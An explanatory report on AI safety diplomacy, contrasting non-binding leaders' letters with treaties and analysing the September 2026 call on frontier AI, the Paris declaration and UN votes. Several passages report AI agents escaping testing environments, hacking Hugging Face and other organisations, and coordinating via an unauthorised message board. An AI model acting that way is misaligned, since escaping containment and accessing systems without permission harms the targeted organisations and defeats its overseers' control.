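# AI safety diplomacy at the United Nations: what non-binding leaders' letters achieve compared with binding agreements

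## How a joint letter, a UN resolution and a treaty bind states

On 21 September 2026, in the week when world leaders meet at the United Nations in New York, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. This September Call concerns frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The signatories ask for independent testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution, but they take on no legal duty themselves. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign.

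What a joint letter can achieve, and whether a treaty would achieve more, depends partly on what each kind of text obliges states to do.

### Where the legal line runs

States make most international law by consenting to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on treaties. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. According to Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), the drafters included that phrase because governments also make agreements that they do not intend to be law. Forteau is the rapporteur on this subject at the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for clarifying and developing international law.

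So the test is what the participants intended. The Commission is still working out how to establish intention. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional text that its drafting committee had settled by June. Under that text, a sentence declaring that a document is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other parts of the document can contradict it. A clause on settling disputes, for example, is odd in a document that supposedly creates no duties. Without such a sentence, a court has to weigh the circumstances of adoption, the participants' later conduct and other signs together, case by case.

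A document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty. The International Court of Justice treated a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty, and in 2025 it found that the "Bata Convention", which Gabon had invoked against Equatorial Guinea, was not one. Santalova notes in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the distinction between treaties and non-binding agreements also became an issue in a newer case, the arbitration between Rwanda and the United Kingdom over their asylum partnership.

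Governments are careful to distinguish non-binding texts from treaties. In the General Assembly's legal committee, nineteen delegations opposed even the Commission's working phrase "non-legally binding international agreements", while fifteen accepted it or did not object. According to Forteau, the opponents objected mainly because their own drafters avoid the word "agreement" in political texts so that nobody mistakes one for a treaty.

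### Letters, declarations and UN decisions

Of the three, a leaders' letter has the least legal force. It may not qualify as a non-binding agreement, because Forteau would reserve that label for texts in which the participants undertake to do something, not those that only set out facts or positions. The September Call consists of requests to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN member states at large. A signatory government that did nothing afterwards might look bad but would breach no legal duty. A leader speaking alone can sometimes bind a state, if the statement is a clear and specific promise and the leader means it to be binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the September Call contains no promise of that kind.

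In a political declaration, states make promises to each other on the understanding that the promises are not law. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set out principles on borders, security and human rights. They specified that it could not be registered with the UN, as treaties must be. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), when a state ignores such a text, others cannot bring a legal claim or demand a legal remedy, but they can still argue from the text, complain in public and retaliate politically. Follow-up meetings do not change the legal position, but unlike a one-off letter, they set a date on which governments must meet and account for what they have done.

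A General Assembly resolution carries the authority of a body in which all 193 UN members have a vote, but under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations about states' conduct. Its decisions are binding on internal UN matters such as the budget, and it can set up new UN bodies and ask for reports. Forteau regards an organisation's resolution as a unilateral act of that organisation, not an agreement among the states behind it, so a government that votes yes supports a recommendation without entering into a contract with the other governments that vote for it.

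By contrast, under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions, including members that were not on the Council when it made them. Abbott and colleagues give the example of Iraq, which the Council required to accept weapons inspections, destroy weapons and pay compensation. Not every Council text is binding. To judge whether one is, lawyers look for verbs such as "decides" rather than "calls upon" or "encourages", and at which Charter powers the Council invokes. A substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

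A binding Security Council resolution is, on paper, the strongest of these instruments. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty, so the Council could in principle impose rules on AI that override what states have agreed among themselves. But the United States and China both hold vetoes, so the Council cannot bind either of them against its will.

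### The steps of a treaty

The Council's power comes from a treaty, the UN Charter. Nearly everything binding in this field derives from a text that governments negotiated, signed and ratified, and each of those steps has its own legal meaning.

Negotiators first agree on a text, which does not yet place any duty on states. States usually sign it next, and for most large treaties signing signals an intention to join but does not make the state a party. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States ended this obligation for the treaty on the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000, by notifying the UN in 2002 that it would not join.

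Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory state agrees to be bound by a treaty. Domestic politics affects this step because many constitutions give parliament a say. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify what the Constitution counts as a treaty. States that did not sign in time can usually accede later and are then equally bound.

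A treaty enters into force once it meets a condition that the negotiators wrote into the text, often a number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications or accessions. Negotiators finished it on 23 May 1969, and it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. Negotiators can also require ratification by particular countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

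From then on, the central duty of *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) applies. Article 26 requires the parties to perform the treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A state that breaches the treaty incurs what Abbott and colleagues call legal responsibility. It owes reparation, and an injured state may respond with proportionate measures, such as withdrawing an equivalent concession. Defences include necessity and, within narrow limits, a fundamental change of circumstances. These rules apply even without an international police force to enforce them, and there usually isn't one.

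Treaties have two limits that are important for AI. A treaty binds only its parties, so one among the countries behind the September Call would place no more duties on the United States or China than the Call does. Parties can also often withdraw. Most arms control agreements copy a clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The clause lets a party withdraw if that party decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues point out that the drafters still meant the clause as a constraint, since the alternative might have been an unconditional right to withdraw.

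### How soft texts harden

Governments can build an agreement in stages, starting with a framework convention that sets a goal, some general duties and a procedure for meeting again. They then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties containing the detailed rules, and each state decides separately whether to join them. For example, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) was binding, but most of its substantive commitments were general or only urged states to act. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with precise rules on ozone-depleting substances, and its parties later added a procedure for handling states that failed to comply.

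A declaration's content can also become binding through customary international law, which applies to states without any signature. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. A declaration alone establishes neither, but it can become evidence of both if states repeat it over the years and act on it. Abbott and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was explicitly aspirational. It contributed to customary law, several countries wrote it into their constitutions, and a later treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, turned much of its content into binding duties.

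Lawyers disagree about how quickly custom can form. Some argue for "instant custom", where a sufficiently broad consensus makes law at once, while others reject the idea. Even the slower process looks difficult for frontier AI. In its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For frontier models, those states would presumably include the United States and China, so a series of declarations without them would be weak evidence of custom.

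According to Fife, members of the Commission pointed out that a non-binding agreement can also have the more modest effect of counting as later practice when a court interprets an existing treaty.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

These texts differ in more than whether they are binding. Abbott and colleagues place international arrangements on three scales that can vary independently.

*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. The rule in the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations that an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and wherever they may be is at the high end. A 1992 statement on managing forests, whose official title begins with "Non-Legally Binding", is at the low end. Much treaty language falls in between, such as the rule that members of the International Monetary Fund must only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

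*Precision* is the degree to which a rule specifies in advance what conduct it requires. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is more precise than "do not drive recklessly". Vague rules work tolerably well inside a country because courts interpret them. Between states there is often no court with authority over the question, so each government interprets the rule for itself, usually in its own favour.

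*Delegation* is the authority that states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Members of the World Trade Organization have delegated a high degree of authority to panels and an appellate tribunal, although the tribunal has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. The 1963 test ban treaty is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost nothing.

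Abbott and colleagues code a range of real arrangements as simply high or low on each scale. A selection:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Ozone Convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the 1992 UN plan on environment and development | Low | High | Moderate |
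| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The Vienna Ozone Convention is a vague treaty, while Agenda 21 is a remarkably detailed declaration. The two-value coding is crude. The paper's table rates the Helsinki Final Act "high" for precision, but its text describes the Act as "moderately precise". The paper also does not treat the table's top row as the best, since a softer form may better suit states with diverging interests. The September Call would rate low on all three scales, close to the Group of 7, although the institution that its signatories want states to explore would involve more delegation.

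### Verification, compliance and effectiveness

None of the three scales measures results. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left results out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether more legalized rules have more effect on conduct. Answering that question requires three more terms.

Verification is how others check that a party does what it promised, through means such as inspections, compulsory reports, satellite images and seismic stations. Not all legally binding agreements provide for it, and some political ones do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty without an inspection system. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, which was only politically binding, the states of the Helsinki process accepted on-site inspections of military activities with no right of refusal.

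A state complies with a text when its conduct matches the terms, whatever caused that conduct. A precise text makes it possible to judge compliance, but Abbott and colleagues note that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess it meaningfully.

Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the text itself caused. An example that Abbott and colleagues use to illustrate precision also shows how effectiveness differs from compliance. If drivers on a road would do 50 miles per hour anyway, a limit of 55 gets perfect compliance and changes nothing, whereas a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. In the same way, a country with no frontier AI developer can promise never to release an untested frontier model and keep that promise indefinitely without changing anything it does. Conversely, if a government pledges to cut emissions of a pollutant by 30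 percent and manages 20, but would have cut nothing without the pledge, the pledge was effective even though the government did not comply with it.

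## What the September 2026 leaders' call and the Paris declaration say

The September Call is fewer than 250 words long, excluding the list of names. The signatories begin with their reasons, writing that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, but that frontier models pose serious risks "if not appropriately managed". They add that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They give no examples, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* mentions the likely ones. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had hacked other organisations during tests.

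The leaders then state two principles without saying who must uphold them: AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and its development and use must be in line with international law. Next, they make their requests, all introduced with "call for".

### The three requests

The leaders' first request is that companies develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.

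"Mandatory" is an odd word here. Testing is mandatory when somebody with authority requires it, and most of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law at home. Instead, they ask companies to write the requirement into their own protocols. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) accurately reported a call for mandatory testing before release, but a reader could easily mistake this for a promise to legislate, which the Call does not contain. The leaders also do not define "sufficient access". An evaluator might get only the chat window that customers use, or might get the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the company's internal test results. Developers and evaluators could disagree for a long time about which is sufficient.

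The second request goes to governments and regional organisations, including the signatories. They should "further develop and coordinate" common standards and become more transparent, partly by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Because the wording is "further develop", a government can count work it has already begun. Countries that have no testing institute of their own stand to gain from wider access, which may be one reason why some signatories are from outside Europe.

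The third request is the most ambitious but has the most cautious verb. It is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of what an AI model can do, at which set duties or consultations begin. Under the Call, the only consequence of crossing one is a meeting. Because the request is only to "explore" the institution, a government could say it had done so after sending an official to a workshop.

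Some press reports made this request sound firmer than it is. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, says the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. In the Call, it would set "standards" and "enable" verification, which could mean only supplying methods for others to use. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reproduces a news agency's summary in which the institution summons states that cross the limits. In the English original, it convenes states when thresholds are crossed, presumably by some company's model. These would be very different proposals in a negotiation, because the summary treats a state as the offender, while the original only brings governments together to talk.

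The three requests depend on each other. Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold unless somebody has tested it, and states won't accept one another's test results without common testing standards. So if companies ignored the first request, the kind of institution described in the third would have very little information to use.

### What the signatories left out

According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call is not binding, does not set up a UN agency or a compulsory global testing regime, and does not specify the thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later.

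The Call also does not set out how such a negotiation would start. It contains no deadline, funding or negotiating mandate. A negotiating mandate is a decision to have diplomats begin bargaining over a text in a particular forum, usually by a particular date. The leaders did not schedule a follow-up meeting either.

The leaders of about twenty governments also did not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times noted. Several technology executives had asked for this earlier in September, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies are among those the governments want to control.

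The two initiators differed slightly in how they spoke about pace. Finnish President Alexander Stubb described three options and preferred cooperation. In the press release that accompanied the Call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the other two are to compete or to withdraw. In the Norwegian version that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote, they are to compete or to slow development down. If the Norwegian wording is closer to what he meant, Stubb considered a slowdown but preferred cooperation. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre came closer to asking for a slowdown. He said that the development of the most advanced models has to proceed at a pace that allows people to keep control of it. That sentence is in the press release but not in the Call. Leaving it out probably made the Call easier to sign, though this is a guess.

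### Who signed the September Call

The list on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland had 22 names on 21 September. Two of them are Finnish, because the prime minister signed as well as the president, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- eleven in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
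- nine elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed, rather than their heads of state or government. No Latin American country was on the list.

The count had changed a day later. Working from the Dutch government's publication of 22 September, Stanciuc gave 21 countries and the Commission. One more country may have joined overnight, or somebody may have subtracted von der Leyen from the 22 names and forgotten that two of the remaining 21 were from Finland. Other leaders could still endorse the statement, so any total needs a date.

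On 22 September, Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absentees. A press report of 24 September included France and Austria among the signatories, so France's absence is clear only for the first two days. Britain's absence was a little surprising, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

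### What the initiators wanted

In their own remarks, Stubb and Støre went further than the text they had signed, which called only for exploring whether to create an international body. Stubb said in the Finnish press release that they were encouraging UN members to take action so that the world has international bodies able to set standards, follow their verification and convene states at the thresholds.

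According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. That agency has a founding treaty, and it inspects states that have accepted inspections in binding agreements. An AI body that resembled it in this respect would also need a treaty, which the September Call does not mention. The comparison is better read as a long-term aim than as a description of what the other leaders endorsed.

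UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day it launched. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he urged member states to carry out the third request, using nearly the same words, including "explore". His statement therefore supported the proposal without strengthening it. The Secretary-General cannot commit member states to anything, but he can keep drawing their attention to a proposal. In the same statement, he welcomed a brief on the loss of human control from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a UN expert body, and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies, to engage with the panel.

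### The Paris AI declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, many of them by video, that ended with a second text. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This Paris AI declaration is separate from the 2018 Paris call on cyberspace. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which follows the presidency's communiqué, the participants included leaders of eight other states, the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, executives of seven companies, researchers and civil society groups. The meeting continued contacts between political leaders and AI companies from the G7 summit in Évian in June.

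The main novelty is that companies signed too. The verbs are also stronger, since the participants "commit" to things instead of calling on others to do them. But the strength of the verb varies with who is promising what. The full text is in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

- **Everyone** (policy makers, researchers and developers) is committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should focus on misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.
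- **Governments** commit to offer secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks. On liability for large-scale damage, they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible.
- **Developers** commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They merely "acknowledge" the risk that users strip the safeguards out of a model.

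The qualifiers are concentrated in the commitment on independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first phrase lets a developer argue that a particular model does not need outside evaluation. The second lets a developer that already admits outside evaluators on narrow terms keep those terms, so a company could fully meet the commitment without changing its practices.

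In much tougher language, the signatories also commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. These are the standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised, so a country whose authorities have done neither has no standards to meet.

Most of these qualifiers were missing from public accounts. In ABC Color's account, developers commit to facilitating evaluation by independent experts, and policy makers commit to clarifying liability. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron said on social media that the meeting had secured commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. That was an overstatement, because a member of the US cabinet took part but the United States did not sign.

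The Paris AI declaration names the September Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", alongside the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit, the Évian meeting and the UN Security Council's 23 September meeting on AI. The Call therefore became a reference point for the next text, which is one thing a non-binding letter can achieve. This is weak evidence of influence, because Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and Bahrain signed both texts, and governments like to cite their own earlier work.

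The September Call asked for testing before deployment, but in November developers did not promise any particular timing. "Sufficient access" for evaluators became access consistent with existing practice. The international institution was reduced to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the capability thresholds were dropped. The November text also added shutdown mechanisms, a public repository and whistleblower channels. The sponsors seem to have given up some of their stronger requests and got companies' signatures on weaker ones, although the drafting history might show otherwise.

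### Six states or nine

Reports disagree about who signed in Paris. An early report, Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page, dated the morning of 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gives 9 November as the date all nine signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still listed six on the evening of 10 November, so states signing overnight may not explain the difference.

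The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight states whose leaders took part in the meeting. Either the three extra governments signed on the day and reporters kept using a first list that left them out, or the Dutch ministry counted everyone who attended as a signatory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) slightly supports the second explanation. It reports that Stubb confirmed Finland's support for the declaration, while Downing Street confirmed only that Burnham had taken part, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The Dutch page still deserves more weight than press reports, because it comes from a government that signed and gives a full, dated list. The Netherlands lists nine states as having signed by 10 November, and six of those are undisputed.

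The sources also differ on how many companies were involved. According to the French communiqué, seven took part. The Dutch page lists nine signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc lists the same nine plus Sakana AI. Google, Meta and China did not sign. Al Bayan also noted that no official representative of the European Union took part, even though the Commission's president had signed the September Call and the EU has its own AI legislation.

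### Scoring the two texts

The scores below give a rough comparison using Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation, precision and delegation. They are judgments about the wording and do not measure results.

| Scale | September Call | Paris AI declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The leaders make requests, mostly of others, and promise nothing specific. | Low, but higher than the Call. Governments and companies "commit", without legal force. |
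| Precision | Low. Testing, access and thresholds all appear, and none has a definition. | Low to moderate. A few concrete items, with qualifiers on the most contested one. |
| Delegation | Low. States should explore an institution, which does not yet exist. | Low. Existing networks and national authorities do the work, and no new body has authority. |

Obligation is the hardest of these scores to determine for the Paris AI declaration, because the text does not say that it is not legally binding. Its status therefore depends on other signs of what the participants intended. It has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or disputes, and companies signed it alongside governments, which would be odd in a treaty. It is probably a political commitment. Its undertakings bring it closer than the September Call to what Forteau would label a non-binding agreement.

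The Paris AI declaration scores slightly higher for precision because outsiders could check some of its promises. In a year's time, they could see whether a government has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and whether the public repository exists. The shutdown mechanisms are harder to check, since they would operate inside a company's own systems and the developers did not promise to let anybody test them. It is hard to think of anything that would show a signatory government had breached the September Call, except perhaps a refusal to share any incident reports at all.

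Neither text gives a third party any power over a signatory. The Paris signatories recognise the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies that work on measuring and evaluating AI, but only for its role in making methods and results more accessible and easier to compare.

### Critics and sponsors

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim of the September Call but thought it misidentified the problem. According to cash.ch, he believes politicians are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on as before. The EU and the US government could act now, he said, by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, and by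 making developers liable. He said the threat of prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp is right that creating a UN institution would take time, since governments would have to explore the idea, negotiate an agreement and then ratify it. However, his alternative does not conflict with the Call, because the European Commission can enforce EU law while it discusses a UN institution. The two would compete only if governments used the Call as an excuse not to enforce the law. That is possible, but Spielkamp would need to show that it is happening. His proposal also relies on the US government, which signed neither text, for half of its force.

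The Paris AI declaration drew a similar complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA, which said that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. Stanciuc also notes the absence of shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger beyond which no developer may train or release a model. Libnanews adds that the French communiqué has no implementation timetable or sanctions. The declaration's wording, especially the clause on independent evaluation, supports these criticisms.

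The sponsors' case is that a modest text that stays open to new signatories can gather signatures, and that those signatures are worth having. None of the sponsors seems to have said this so plainly. Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, came closest when an NRK interviewer asked him what a call changes. He more or less conceded the interviewer's point, then said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore explained his signature by saying that countries must keep finding practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries.

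For a country like Norway this is a reasonable argument, since it cannot regulate a laboratory in California and gives up almost nothing by signing a joint letter. It is harder to establish from these two texts whether modest wording attracts signatures. The September Call started with 20 countries from several regions, which is respectable for a document that proposes a new international institution. The Paris AI declaration has more demanding terms and at most nine signatory states, but Macron's meeting was much smaller than a UN high-level week, so the comparison is not fair. Britain and Japan stayed out of the September Call at first and then appeared on the Dutch list for Paris, where the proposed institution had become a "cooperation mechanism". If those two did in fact sign, that fits the idea that weaker wording draws in more governments.

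The United States and China are a problem for this argument. Neither had signed the September Call at launch, and neither signed in Paris. Making the texts non-binding was therefore not enough to bring in the two countries whose companies matter most, and they must have had reasons other than legal obligation for not signing.

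## How states have voted and argued on AI at the United Nations

The United States and China have given some of those reasons at the UN, where governments have been voting and making speeches on AI since 2024. Votes in the General Assembly are only limited evidence of what states will accept, because the Assembly can only make recommendations and a government can vote yes without taking on a legal obligation. When the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, it means only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for one.

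The Assembly does much of its work in committees that include all 193 members. The First Committee covers disarmament, and the Second covers economic development. The full Assembly, or plenary, then decides again on what the committees send it, usually with a similar result. The table lists the main decisions on AI, apart from those on autonomous weapons. It includes the US position because that has changed the most.

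| Date | Subject | For, against, abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | No vote | Led the text |
| July 2024 | Helping developing countries build AI capacity | No vote | Accepted it |
| Late 2024 | Military AI (First Committee) | 165, 2, 6 | For |
| August 2025 | Setting up a scientific panel and a dialogue | No vote | Accepted it |
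| Late 2025 | Military AI again | Adopted, with 5 against | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | 117, 2, 2 | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and dialogue (Second Committee) | 79, 57, probably 47 | Against |

### From consensus to recorded votes

The March 2024 resolution was the Assembly's first on AI alone. The United States proposed it, and the Assembly encouraged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and to help poorer countries benefit from them. China's resolution followed in July. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that 140 countries supported it, but that is roughly the number of co-sponsors, so it isn't comparable with the vote counts in the table.

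Both texts cover only civilian AI, and each of the two rivals accepted the other's text. They could then agree at the UN on general good conduct, as long as no state had to accept binding obligations.

In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital policy annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

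Diplomats spent January to August 2025 negotiating the details. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the draft of 24 June added a statement that the resolution concerned only non-military AI. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* identifies a later change as the most significant. The fourth revision required governments to negotiate a declaration on priorities for international AI governance, whereas the final version only requires the co-chairs of the second dialogue to consult governments to agree on "common understandings". The declaration would presumably have been non-binding too, so at least some governments were unwilling to commit even to negotiating a non-binding text.

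The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The United States did not ask for a vote, though it was willing to oppose another resolution alone. At the same meeting, according to the UN's press summary, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

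### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the rules for both bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

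The Panel's main task is to write an annual report that summarises and analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular topics, and it updates the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly gave it no power to test models or demand information from companies.

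The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Participants discuss safety, human rights, open-source models, gaps in capacity between countries and how national rules can work together. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary, but the Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

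The Assembly also gave neither body a dedicated budget. The Secretary-General has to support both from existing resources, topped up by voluntary contributions. In its 2027–28 session, the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue, as part of a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

Although the Panel has little power, the United States objected when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition this century. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes a further reason: "We will not cede authority over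 AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The representative also complained that the selection of the members had not been transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The list of nationalities published by IISD, an environmental and development institute, includes two nominees from the United States.

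The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine explained that it supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who its delegate said managed a leading state-owned bank. In the same debate, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" in which those countries have a fair say. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

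By late 2026 the Panel had produced more than might be expected from an unfunded body in its first year. It briefed the Assembly at an informal meeting in June (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026) and published a preliminary report on opportunities and risks at the start of July (RCC, *Opportunities and Risks of AI*, 2026). In September it published a brief on misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief details how OpenAI's agents coordinated July's attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. The brief appeared two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body. But the Panel can only work with existing research and what companies choose to disclose.

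The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led its work on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they report that 170 countries attended and found "some common ground" on mechanisms for governing AI. They had reason to present the Dialogue favourably, yet most of their article is about what is still missing. They write that the scientists on the Panel and the diplomats in the Dialogue have no structured way of talking to each other. Poorer countries also need money to take part, so they propose a trust fund like the one for the UN's climate science panel. They also want new systems to be independently tested against agreed thresholds before release, which is close to what the September Call, published on the same day as their article, asks for. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

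### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That week, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a briefing on frontier AI, the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international peace and security, and therefore the Council's business, because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

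The United States disagreed that the UN should govern AI at all. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that President Donald Trump had told the Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. In the Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

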